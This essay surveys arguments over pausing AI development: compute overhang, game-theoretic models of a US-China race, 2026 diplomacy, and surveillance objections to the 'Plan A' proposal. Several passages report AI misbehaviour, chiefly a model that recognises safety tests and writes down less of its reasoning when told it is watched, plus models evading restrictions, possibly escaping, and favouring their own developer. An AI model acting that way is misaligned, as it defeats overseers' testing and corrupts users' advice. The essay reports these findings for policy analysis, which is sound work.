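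In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once halted, would never restart. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, future people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

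Grace's first point is persuasive, and Barnett's essay gives it some support. He argues that AI would make any country that broke the agreement enormously rich, so only something like a world government could enforce it for more than a few decades. If he is right, most long pauses would collapse before they became permanent. One commenter on his essay wrote that states would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule to preserve it. But Grace's second point is too strong if we count only people now alive. Ten unnecessary years of delay could result in up to 600 million deaths, about as many as a 7.5 per cent chance of extinction would cause on average. Her comparison is much stronger for someone who also counts future generations, or who thinks that AI would very probably kill everyone.

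Other commenters objected that Barnett was arguing against an indefinite pause, when a limited one could still be worthwhile. One wanted governments to build a "stop button" before anyone knew how much time they would need. Barnett answered that he was unsure about short pauses and had argued mainly against indefinite ones. He preferred compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for powerful systems.

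### The jump when a pause ends

A pause could also end badly because the means of building AI would improve while nobody was allowed to use them. Factories would keep making chips, and researchers would keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. Once the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

After a four-year pause, a company could get nearly 200 times as much from the same budget as when the pause began, if algorithms and hardware kept improving at past rates. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over four years, that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 64. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years, which would add a further factor of about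 three. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, and its range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives anything from an 11-fold reduction to one of more than 700-fold.

This assumes that progress would continue at its old speed. Carlsmith expects it to slow down, since much research on algorithms requires experiments that need a lot of computing power. The draft treaty's controls on research and chips would slow it further.

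Governments could also lift the limits gradually, raising the permitted size of a training run in steps and testing the models at each one. Plan A uses rising caps of this kind, and Carlsmith would apply the restraints afresh at every new level of capability. Ending a halt this way, by agreement, would let society get used to each new generation of AI. The jump is therefore mainly a danger if the halt collapses in mutual accusations of cheating, which would give everyone a reason to use whatever they had stored up. Barnett adds that people would see the jump coming and might keep extending the pause to avoid it.

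A badly managed halt could cause either a jump in capabilities when it ended or an AI winter, but it is unlikely to cause both in full. If investors lost interest and stopped paying for chips and research, much less of either would build up to produce a jump. If they kept spending in the hope of a restart, development would not be hard to revive.

### Learning safety by building

Many opponents of an early pause argue that people learn how to make AI safe mainly by building it. If the world had stopped at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, researchers would have had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. Most of the evidence about how models deceive users, exploit flaws in their tasks or evade restrictions comes from later systems. For the same reason, Hanson thinks people would learn little during a pause.

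Bostrom builds this idea into a more detailed model of timing. Researchers make moderate progress on safety before they have access to the system they ultimately need to make safe. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them, so they progress very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, until the easy discoveries run out. Bostrom summarizes the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, it is often best to pause for months or a few years just before full deployment, and sometimes to hurry through the earlier stages to get there.

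Plan A answers the GPT-2 example similarly, by proposing that the long pause come later, once AI can do much of the safety research itself. Carlsmith also sees AI-assisted research as the main reason to buy time, because human alignment researchers are few and slow.

The example of GPT-2 is a good argument against having stopped in 2019, but a weaker one against stopping now. After a halt, researchers could still spend years studying and testing existing models, which are far more capable than GPT-2 and which they have not come close to understanding. But they would lose the chance to discover problems that appear only in stronger systems, and this loss is real if such problems appear before the systems become dangerous.

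Advocates of an early halt doubt that people could reliably recognise the right moment to stop. 80,000 Hours adds that by the time a dangerous model exists, somebody could steal it or it might try to escape. A late pause would also come when the model is most valuable and each company has most to fear from a rival that keeps going.

Bostrom's windfall of safety research also depends on researchers being able to learn the truth about the finished system. In one version of his model, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a few tests would tend to expose a dangerous system. But 80,000 Hours reports that Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. If more capable models are better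 at recognising tests, dangerous systems may pass far more often than Bostrom assumes. Researchers might then learn less from the finished system than he expects, which would weaken the case for hurrying to build it.

### Whether governments would use the time well

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, disputes the idea that superintelligence would be safer if it arrived later. Advocates of delay, he writes, assume that if it arrived in 2032 instead of 2027, the world would have used the extra five years to prepare. He sees no reason to expect that. He thinks the Obama administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than the Biden administration, and Eisenhower's better still. Institutions go through long declines and occasional revivals, and he believes American institutions are now declining.

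Landau-Taylor doubts that superintelligence is coming soon. If he thought it was, he would want it sooner, before the decline went further. He argues that since nobody knows when it will arrive, an arbitrary delay might move it into a better period or a worse one. He would rather improve governments, universities and companies directly, which would help whenever superintelligence arrived. The only worked-out reason he finds to expect better decisions after a delay is Yudkowsky's plan to wait for people with enhanced intelligence.

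But delay might help for simpler reasons. Companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, some of which they can avoid by taking more time over methods they already know. 80,000 Hours describes how OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, which didn't require the American government to improve. Alignment research can also advance in a country whose politics are getting worse.

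A government may come to understand AI better even if it does not become more competent in general. Carlsmith expects changes in political will as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of danger builds up. Barnett, who opposes a long pause, likewise expects public attention to AI risks to grow as the systems become more powerful. Some of this learning depends on continued development, so an early halt might slow it.

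Landau-Taylor's comparison of presidents is an impression, and he offers no measure of how well each would have dealt with AI. If he is right about the decline, it is a serious problem for a halt lasting decades, because the inspectors and diplomats maintaining it would come from the same failing institutions. The decline is a weaker objection to a delay of a few years, in which institutions would have less time to decay and researchers could still make the easiest gains in safety. It also does not show that rapid development is safe, since the governments he distrusts would have to deal with superintelligence as soon as it arrived.

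## The objection that rival states will not agree

Many critics, including some who accept the danger, think governments will never agree to a halt. If superintelligence worked, its owner would have a decisive advantage in war and trade. These critics expect no great power to give that up, especially when a rival might promise to stop and keep building in secret.

### The race as a game

Whether racing makes sense depends on how dangerous a government believes the technology is. Katja Grace illustrates this with a simple game in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If the weapon is harmless to its builders, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. But when both build, each ends up one unit poorer than if neither had.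 This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people usually picture an arms race.

Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose ten units, a loss that represents the destruction of the world. The table applies her game to the United States and China with that chance at 50 per cent. The American result comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
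|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **United States races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better to hold back too, because it gets 0 instead of −1. If China races, the United States does better to race, because it gets −6 instead of −10. The same is true for China, so mutual restraint and a race are each stable once both sides expect it.

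If the chance of disaster is *p*, racing alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, racing together is worth −1 − 10*p*, and being left behind is worth −10. The game is a prisoner's dilemma until *p* reaches 45 per cent, when mutual restraint becomes stable. Above 90 per cent, racing is the worse choice whatever the rival does.

Grace says she made up the numbers, and they make extinction no worse than defeat. If extinction were ten times as bad as defeat, racing alone would be worth 9 − 110*p*, and mutual restraint would be stable once *p* reached about 8 per cent. The upper threshold would stay at 90 per cent, because in this game a second racer adds nothing to the danger the first already creates for everyone.

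Between the two thresholds, a government's choice depends on how far it trusts the other side. Suppose it considers extinction ten times as bad as defeat and puts the danger at 10 per cent. It should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. If it puts the danger at 20 per cent, it needs to be only 35 per cent sure. If inspection works, it could provide some of that confidence.

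Both governments have to be worried, however. If Washington thought the danger was 2 per cent, it would race, and Beijing would then do better to race as well, even if it thought the danger was 20 per cent. Yudkowsky puts the danger so high that no sane government would race, so in his view the political problem is mostly one of persuasion. Grace compares this case to the whole world not eating sand, which requires no treaty because everyone knows it is a bad idea. Critics who expect a race are therefore predicting, in part, that leaders will not come to believe what Yudkowsky believes.

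Even a prisoner's dilemma does not rule out a treaty, because both players prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race and would gain from an agreement with a way to catch and punish violators. A treaty is harder to reach when one side expects to win. Suppose that extinction is again no worse than defeat, that its chance is 10 per cent, and that one of two racing countries will finish first and take ten units from the other. A country with an 80 per cent chance of finishing first would expect to gain 3.4 units from the race, so it would refuse a deal that offered only safety. Its rival would expect to lose 7.4 units and would be eager to sign. If each country put its own chance of winning at two in three, both would refuse, though they could not both be right. But if extinction were ten times as bad as defeat, neither country should want to race, even if it were certain to win.

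Grace also built a fuller model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, an unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a country that puts everything into safety gives up all chance of finishing first. Even then, the country does best in the model by putting everything into safety, because the rival gets half the benefit of the country's safety work, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. She admits the model is flawed in many ways. It assumes that the rival would use the research and would usually do something good with an aligned AI. A government that dreaded living under its rival would reject the assumption that the rival would use an aligned AI well.

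### What the arms-control record can show

The writer Sebastian Mallaby called in *Foreign Affairs* for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a commentary on the conservative American news site Free Beacon, replies that the nuclear treaty failed. There were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified it, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The commentary mainly credits American power for the restraint that did occur. Allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, and politicians in South Korea and Japan are now less sure that it would.

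But nuclear weapons have spread far less than people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Of the four countries that Free Beacon counts against the treaty, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and Israel probably had its first weapons before the treaty took effect. The fourth, North Korea, is the only country that has joined and then built a bomb.

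The commentary may still be right that American protection did more than the treaty. If so, a signature alone would not keep smaller countries out of an AI race, and the leading powers would have to offer them something in return. The draft treaty reserves chips for members for this purpose.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging in two other respects. First, the world has survived nine nuclear powers, whereas on Yudkowsky's argument it would not survive one superintelligence built with present methods. Second, the treaty let the five strongest countries keep their weapons, while a halt would have to bind the two leaders in AI first. The five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but none has disarmed.

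The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer parallel. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. It shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive limits for three decades. But each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither gave up anything it expected to decide the contest between them.

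Grace uses a wider range of examples to challenge the idea that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Safety or ethical concerns have also slowed nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Countries with very different cultures have largely avoided cloning people or editing their genes, without any explicit agreement, although either practice might have made them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

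These examples are good evidence against the claim that whatever can be built will be built, but weaker evidence about a contest between great powers, since hardly any of the technologies would have let one country dominate another. Grace includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but adds that these may not be useful. Advanced AI is already useful, and governments expect it to become much more so.

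AI might be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons in one respect. A country can build a nuclear weapon without risking its own destruction, whereas the builders of a misaligned superintelligence would die with everyone else. If leaders came to believe that, they would lose most of their reason to build it. If they continued to think of AI as a powerful weapon with some risk of accidents, the nuclear record would be the better guide to how they would act.

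Free Beacon also argues that it is too late to keep AI hacking tools from spreading. Chinese hackers have already used a system built on a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and Free Beacon says no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in return for a promise. This is a serious objection to banning such tools, but a weaker one to the draft treaty, which would let countries keep running the models they have.

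### Whether China would want a deal

Plan A predicts that China will be easier to persuade than the United States. In its scenario, the United States is well ahead in both AI and computing power by 2029, so China faces the prospect of an overwhelmingly strong rival. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause likewise argues that China has more to gain from one because it is losing the race. The supporter adds that lower-level discussions with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well. Krueger, the protest speaker, says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down.

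The blogger 1a3orn doubts that China will see itself as losing. He puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months. The United States also leads in commercial jets and in the tonnage it launches into orbit, but China leads in many areas, including batteries, solar panels, rare earths, power plants, and industrial and humanoid robots. He is unsure whether the AI lead will grow or shrink, whether an eight-month lead would bring general dominance, and, if so, whether Beijing would recognise the danger in time. He argues that a rising and confident country is unlikely to decide within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to save itself. He suspects that Plan A expects China to come to share its beliefs because it takes those beliefs to be true.

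One author replied that if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, there would indeed be much less reason to expect China to want a deal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side falling behind generally gains more from a deal. 1a3orn accepted this.

The reply works only if each side judges the race accurately. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American national security official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that situation, both countries might expect to win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems confident. He told CNBC in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should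 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A country that is behind may also refuse an agreement that would keep it there. Beijing objects to three-way nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow for this reason. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, calls such talks neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. In the same article, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan suspects that the United States wants to manage the risks of AI jointly with China while keeping its own lead. China would therefore probably judge a proposed halt by its effect on that lead. The draft treaty would stop both countries at the same limit, which would deny the Americans further progress but leave them with more chips and better models. Plan A raises both countries' caps together,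 which would give China a chance to catch up but also give Washington a reason to dislike the plan.

1a3orn raises another obstacle to Plan A, which would require a senior official in Washington or Beijing to put much of the country's economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. That official would be accepting a concrete danger to avert one that seemed diffuse and uncertain. China might decide that it depended less on AI chips than America did and destroy both countries' chips to gain an advantage. Or it might worry that an erratic American president would destroy them over an unrelated quarrel. 1a3orn points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether anything dangerous is happening.

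He argues that Plan A's lack of decision procedures also makes agreement harder, because countries sign agreements partly to settle disputes by better means than threats, as members of the World Trade Organization do. The author replied that he would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present. Such an arrangement may be an improvement, but that does not explain why a cautious government would sign. Adding a dispute procedure could make the agreement easier to accept, although a side that could be outvoted would probably reject it.

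Grace argues that if the United States would slow down but for its fear of China, as the usual complaint implies, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree. One government would have to be worried enough to make the proposal, and the other would have to be willing to listen.

### What governments did in 2026

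On September 24, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, President Trump ruled out joint limits on AI. He said that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The visit nevertheless led the two governments to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not imply AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

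An incident channel requires some of the same preparation as a larger agreement. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. But an incident channel does not limit anyone's AI, and McGuire thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow.

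Before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two sides would use the meeting to advance the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel. None of these would require either country to slow AI development. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump, who was in Shenzhen for a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, told them he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

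Trump sounded different a day later, back in Washington. He said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent gave CNBC a more definite result, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

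That commitment might matter a great deal in a crisis, but it restricts how armies use AI and leaves companies free to make it more capable. In the same press conference, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

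Chinese officials have been more willing to speak of control. In the summer of 2026 Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, and called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks. These statements give some support to Krueger's impression, but they commit China to nothing that an inspector could check. Calls for cooperation also suit a country that wants to prevent further controls on chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the spiral of American export controls.

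Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that goes much further than anything the White House supports. According to Free Beacon, it would ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States and related exports, and its sponsors say it would stop a global race. The Free Beacon commentary calls this unilateral disarmament. Alexander's complaint that critics attack a one-sided pause holds for critics of PauseAI and Yudkowsky, but this bill would restrict American growth through American law alone, so critics of one-sided measures are objecting to a real proposal. The bill would not quite pause AI development, however, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

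Public opposition to data centres is easier to see than support for halting AI development. WGCU reports that voters from both parties showed in the November 2026 midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and that growing technology outages had led Trump to replace his cyber director. But much of the local anger is about noise and environmental damage. A voter who wants a data centre out of her town may be happy for another state to have it. Such voters could help pass a law that slows construction, but they would not necessarily support a treaty with China.

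Thousands of AI company employees signed the July letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI research, a request closer to what the advocates want. In 2022 Grace quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that a campaign to slow AI would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. The letter suggests that he was too pessimistic about many researchers, though the signers asked for the means to slow down without committing anyone to use them.

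The critics' prediction that rival states will not agree to a halt has held up so far. Neither government has proposed one, and both still treat AI as a contest. But Trump went from refusing guardrails to promising them within eight weeks, so it would be rash to assume that his position, or his successor's, will stay the same for years.

### The difference between unlikely and hopeless

Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent, so it is hard to argue that the proposal rests on a naive expectation that governments will agree. Scher and colleagues likewise admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. For both proposals, the useful questions are how much work on them could raise the odds of success and whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

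Suppose the chance of total catastrophe is 15 per cent with Plan A, which is Kokotajlo's figure, and 40 per cent without it, which is only an illustration. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption from 10 to 11 per cent would then reduce the overall risk by a quarter of a percentage point, equivalent to saving about 21 million of the people now alive. The campaign would be extremely valuable even though it would probably still fail. If the same people could instead cut the risk by half a point by improving security at AI companies, they should do that. Low odds can therefore be a good reason to choose a different project, but a critic who argues this needs to say which project and how much it would achieve.

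Grace thinks people have held coordination between governments to a stricter standard than AI alignment. She writes that researchers spent about a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, then dismissed coordination as too ambitious. Persuading the United States and China to agree may be extremely hard, but she doubts that it is much harder than aligning a superintelligence before anyone else builds a dangerous one.

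Trying to reach agreement can also be useful even if it fails at first. If the two governments planned a pause in advance, as the supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests, they would not have to devise one from scratch after an AI accident frightened them. This argument is strongest for inexpensive preparations, such as the incident channel and research on inspection. It does not justify relying on a treaty to arrive in time, and anyone who neglected every other safeguard for that reason would deserve to be called naive.

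The race game also supports Bensinger's warning that calling a proposal unlikely can make it unlikely. If each government will hold back only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will too, officials who hear that the other side will never agree will race, even though both sides would prefer to stop. Telling them that the other side can be trusted would not solve this, because a government that wrongly believed it would be left behind. Each government would need evidence of what the other wants, and one way to get it is to make a specific offer and see how the other responds.

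## The objection that a halt would give governments too much power

Some critics would oppose a halt even if the United States and China were ready to agree on one, because of the powers that governments would need to enforce it. Most of this argument has been about Plan A, even though it would let AI development continue, because it describes its controls in unusual detail. Those controls are meant to disperse power. Axios' *First look* (2026), a report on the plan's release, lists spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the plan's methods. Critics expect the controls to concentrate power instead.

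### Krier's objections to Plan A

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and used to work for the British government, published nine objections to the plan. Its authors quote them at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier calls much of the plan "very unrealistic and deeply naive from a political perspective". He doubts that China would sign, and he thinks the authors underestimate what states do with power.

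Krier argues that concentrated commercial power is bad, but that states made more of the horrors of the past possible than commerce did. Plan A would give governments network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, and the means to shut down 90 per cent of the computing power used for training. Krier thinks Plan A barely addresses how a government could abuse this. Its inspections are designed to catch a company or country that breaks the deal, and he sees little in them that would catch an official who misuses it. He writes that if the worry is that AI companies will hold too much power, giving that power to someone else does not solve the problem.

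He also dislikes how much officials would decide. A small elite would choose which research to permit, cap the world's computing power and robots, and collect the profits from the scarcity it created. He compares this to central planning. He would rather let societies muddle through by trial and error, with precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. He finds it unimaginative to expect AI to cure cancer yet propose only top-down controls for governing it.

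Plan A proposes no central planner. Regulators would ban only the most dangerous kinds of research, and private companies would do the rest. One author called tradable permits about the most libertarian way to enforce a cap. But governments would still set the cap, and with it the pace of the whole economy, so Krier's comparison is wrong about the trading but closer to right about the cap. The same author conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real disadvantage if they are likely to do it badly.

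The plan's citizens' dividend raises a related problem. Krier notes that in the scenario, permit revenue pays each American the equivalent of $1 million a year by 2035. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the dividend would spread economic power more widely. But he said that much of people's political influence comes from their work, their money and their freedom to leave, and that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". A state that provides most of its citizens' income can threaten to stop paying. Any society in which AI did nearly all the work would face this problem, with or without Plan A.

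The authors largely conceded Krier's criticism of a "heavy tax on AI persuasion", writing that they "don't love" their own solution and hoped somebody would work out a better one. Kokotajlo's interview offers a somewhat clearer version, in which the United States and China might agree that AIs should refuse to help with political advertisements. Either way, somebody has to decide what counts as persuasion, and a government could easily apply the term to its critics.

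The tone of the authors' reply also became an issue. It opened with a list of "false representations", in which one reader counted 16 quotations from Krier. The reader agreed that some of them misrepresented the plan, including the suggestion that its authors regret the lack of a world planner, but others looked like ordinary disagreements. For instance, compulsory openness is a very large change at the start, so Krier could fairly say that the plan "bakes in too much". One author answered that all the quotations still seemed misleading to varying degrees, but that he was too busy to sort them.

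Another reader found the reply too angry and said it made him think better of Krier. This reader defended Krier's phrase "de facto nationalisation". The reply's point that companies would stay in private hands is true, but Krier had not said that governments would formally take them over. A company that must publish its methods and obey a cap on its products has lost much of the control owners normally have.

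### Powers that governments already have

The authors mainly answer that Krier underestimates how much power governments already have over AI. An American president can use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to take control of a company's work, or use export controls to block its products. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander notes that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026 and let it return only after the company promised more safeguards.

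Alexander also lists chip rules that the Trump administration adopted that January. Chipmakers had to check their customers' identities, make sure that those customers did the same with their own customers, and certify that the chips were physically secure. He writes that almost nobody noticed the rules and that, as far as he knows, none of the people who called Plan A dystopian had said anything about them.

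Alexander compares Plan A's chip controls with the American rules for Xanax, an anxiety drug that can be addictive. Factories and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspection, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Doctors and patients find these rules very annoying, but they haven't produced a police state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries in regulatory burden to about the 95th percentile.

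Under the plan, nobody would need a licence for a laptop. The plan estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of these devices nearly doubled, governments might tax them or require chips that could not train AI.

This is a good answer to the claim that registering chips must lead to tyranny, but a weaker one to people who worry about the data the chips process. An inspector at a Xanax factory learns nothing about the patients, while a data centre handles people's letters, business plans and private questions. The critics may be inconsistent in staying silent about the January rules, but those rules could still be harmful.

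The comparison with existing powers also leaves out how hard those powers are to use. One reader of the authors' reply pointed out that a president who tries to commandeer a company uses up a lot of political capital and may lose in court. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* made a similar point about private conversations. American officials can demand recorded chats if they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. Even if they lie about their reasons, they still have to get the data from a company. Direct access through the hardware would remove that step. A government can therefore become more powerful without new legal authority, because nobody is left in a position to refuse.

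### What governments could read

1a3orn makes the most detailed version of the surveillance objection. Plan A would confine nearly all serious AI use to monitored data centres, where governments could get access to the unencrypted text by tapping the optical cables. Plan A also predicts that AI will run almost the whole economy, so this text would include businesses' requests for advice, engineers' design work and candidates' campaign plans. 1a3orn asks whether people would accept a government with physical access to every file on their computers.

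The plan does include zero data retention, a promise by AI companies not to store what their customers ask. According to 1a3orn, the plan caps this service at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide and offers it only on relatively weak models. A further 100 million could run under a probabilistic version of the promise, and 100 billion would have none. If data centres used all three allowances in full, 99.9 per cent of the computing power would carry no promise. Much of that power would presumably go to robots and research, so the share of private conversations without protection might be lower. But companies and political campaigns would also do much of their work on the unprotected computing power.

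Alexander answers the surveillance charge partly by pointing out that AI companies already read some of their customers' conversations and may report them. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen of its staff had debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander suggests that Plan A's zero data retention is the only likely way to end this monitoring. That claim looks too generous given the caps 1a3orn describes, because the retention promise would cover so little of the computing power.

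1a3orn also complains that nobody could enforce the promise. The authors devised elaborate ways to stop either country leaving the deal, but no comparable way to hold a government to the privacy rules. "They have a hope, which is not a plan", he writes. One of the authors replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that only Plan S could seriously be called less frightening. He also conceded that governments could start with Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version without the privacy rules, and asked whether anyone had a proposal that would prevent this.

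Part of the dispute is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Plan A would stop companies releasing new ones after 2030. 1a3orn argues that such models protect even people who never use them, much as strong encryption does. If plenty of ordinary people use encryption, the police can't treat it as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to it. A commenter answered that governments will probably suppress powerful open-weight models anyway, for fear of criminals and terrorists. 1a3orn agreed that the models' chances were low, but saw no reason to stop fighting for them.

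Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies would go on giving away models that cost billions to train. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their methods, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. A customer who distrusted the American government could then use a model from another country. Alexander is less confident about this, because foreign companies usually block American users when Washington tells them to.

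The commenter who had defended Plan A thought competition might preserve privacy. Companies that could not offer smarter models than their rivals would need another selling point, and European governments that relied on a shared AI would want to check that none of them was spying on the others. 1a3orn doubted that foreigners would get the same protection.

One of Plan A's authors wrote that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban on open weights and with far more zero-retention computing. If he is right, 1a3orn is objecting to terms that negotiators could change without giving up the slowdown. But another commenter expected terrorists to use open-weight models to engineer pandemics if the ban were dropped. The author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that better defences might prevent the worst.

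Kokotajlo also hopes to limit surveillance with a new kind of audit. An AI would examine a person's data where it was stored, answer one question, such as whether the person was a terrorist, and then delete itself. The government would learn nothing else. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a president who wanted to be a dictator would find a way round this. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect huge amounts of data and that he wants to limit what they do with it. But the protection depends on who chooses the question, because the same audit could be used to find members of the opposition.

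### Letting the public watch the watchers

Plan A relies more on openness. Kokotajlo compares total research transparency to listing the ingredients on food, which lets shoppers check a company's claim that a product is healthy. He also describes an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to choose between a job that paid more and one that the user cared about more. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job when that job was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. If the training records were public, outsiders could look for signs that someone had introduced the bias deliberately.

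Boaz Barak of OpenAI likes this part of Plan A, though he doesn't agree with all of it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the debate, quotes him contrasting it with the idea that safety means keeping information secret and reserving frontier models for laboratories, governments and chosen partners. His worry about restricting AI to a few therefore counts in favour of Plan A but would count against the draft treaty, which would ban publishing much of the same research.

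It is unclear how much the public would learn. One author acknowledged that most of the training data would be kept in a closed database, which outsiders could examine only through AIs. A reader who preferred access to the weights argued that researchers already have a fair number of techniques for studying a finished model, but fewer that need its code and data. Another thought the weights would matter more as developers rely more on training by reward, because the code may not reveal what a model has learned from that training. The authors would still keep the weights secret to prevent misuse.

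Openness also works better against some abuses than others. Published logs could help expose a president who had ordered a company to build a loyal AI. They would not expose an agency quietly copying conversations from the data centres that serve customers, because the plan keeps those conversations private and publishes no logs of them.

Even full information is of little use to people who can't act on it. Krier quotes the plan's claim that the Chinese and American publics will be able to see "what regulators are doing and why", and asks whether its authors know how the Chinese state works. Their reply explains why China might want a deal but does not answer Krier's question. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes the related criticism that the plan ignores how AI could concentrate power further in China's Party-state. Foreign experts could still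 study Chinese training records and raise an alarm, but Chinese citizens who agreed with them would have no election in which to express that view.

Kokotajlo accepts that openness has limits in America too. When Rodriguez asked whether public scrutiny would be enough to stop a president determined to rule as a dictator, Kokotajlo said it would not. He considers scrutiny one of the most important first steps and would add others, including honest AI advisers that help voters notice when they are losing power.

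### Who would decide, and who could pull the switch

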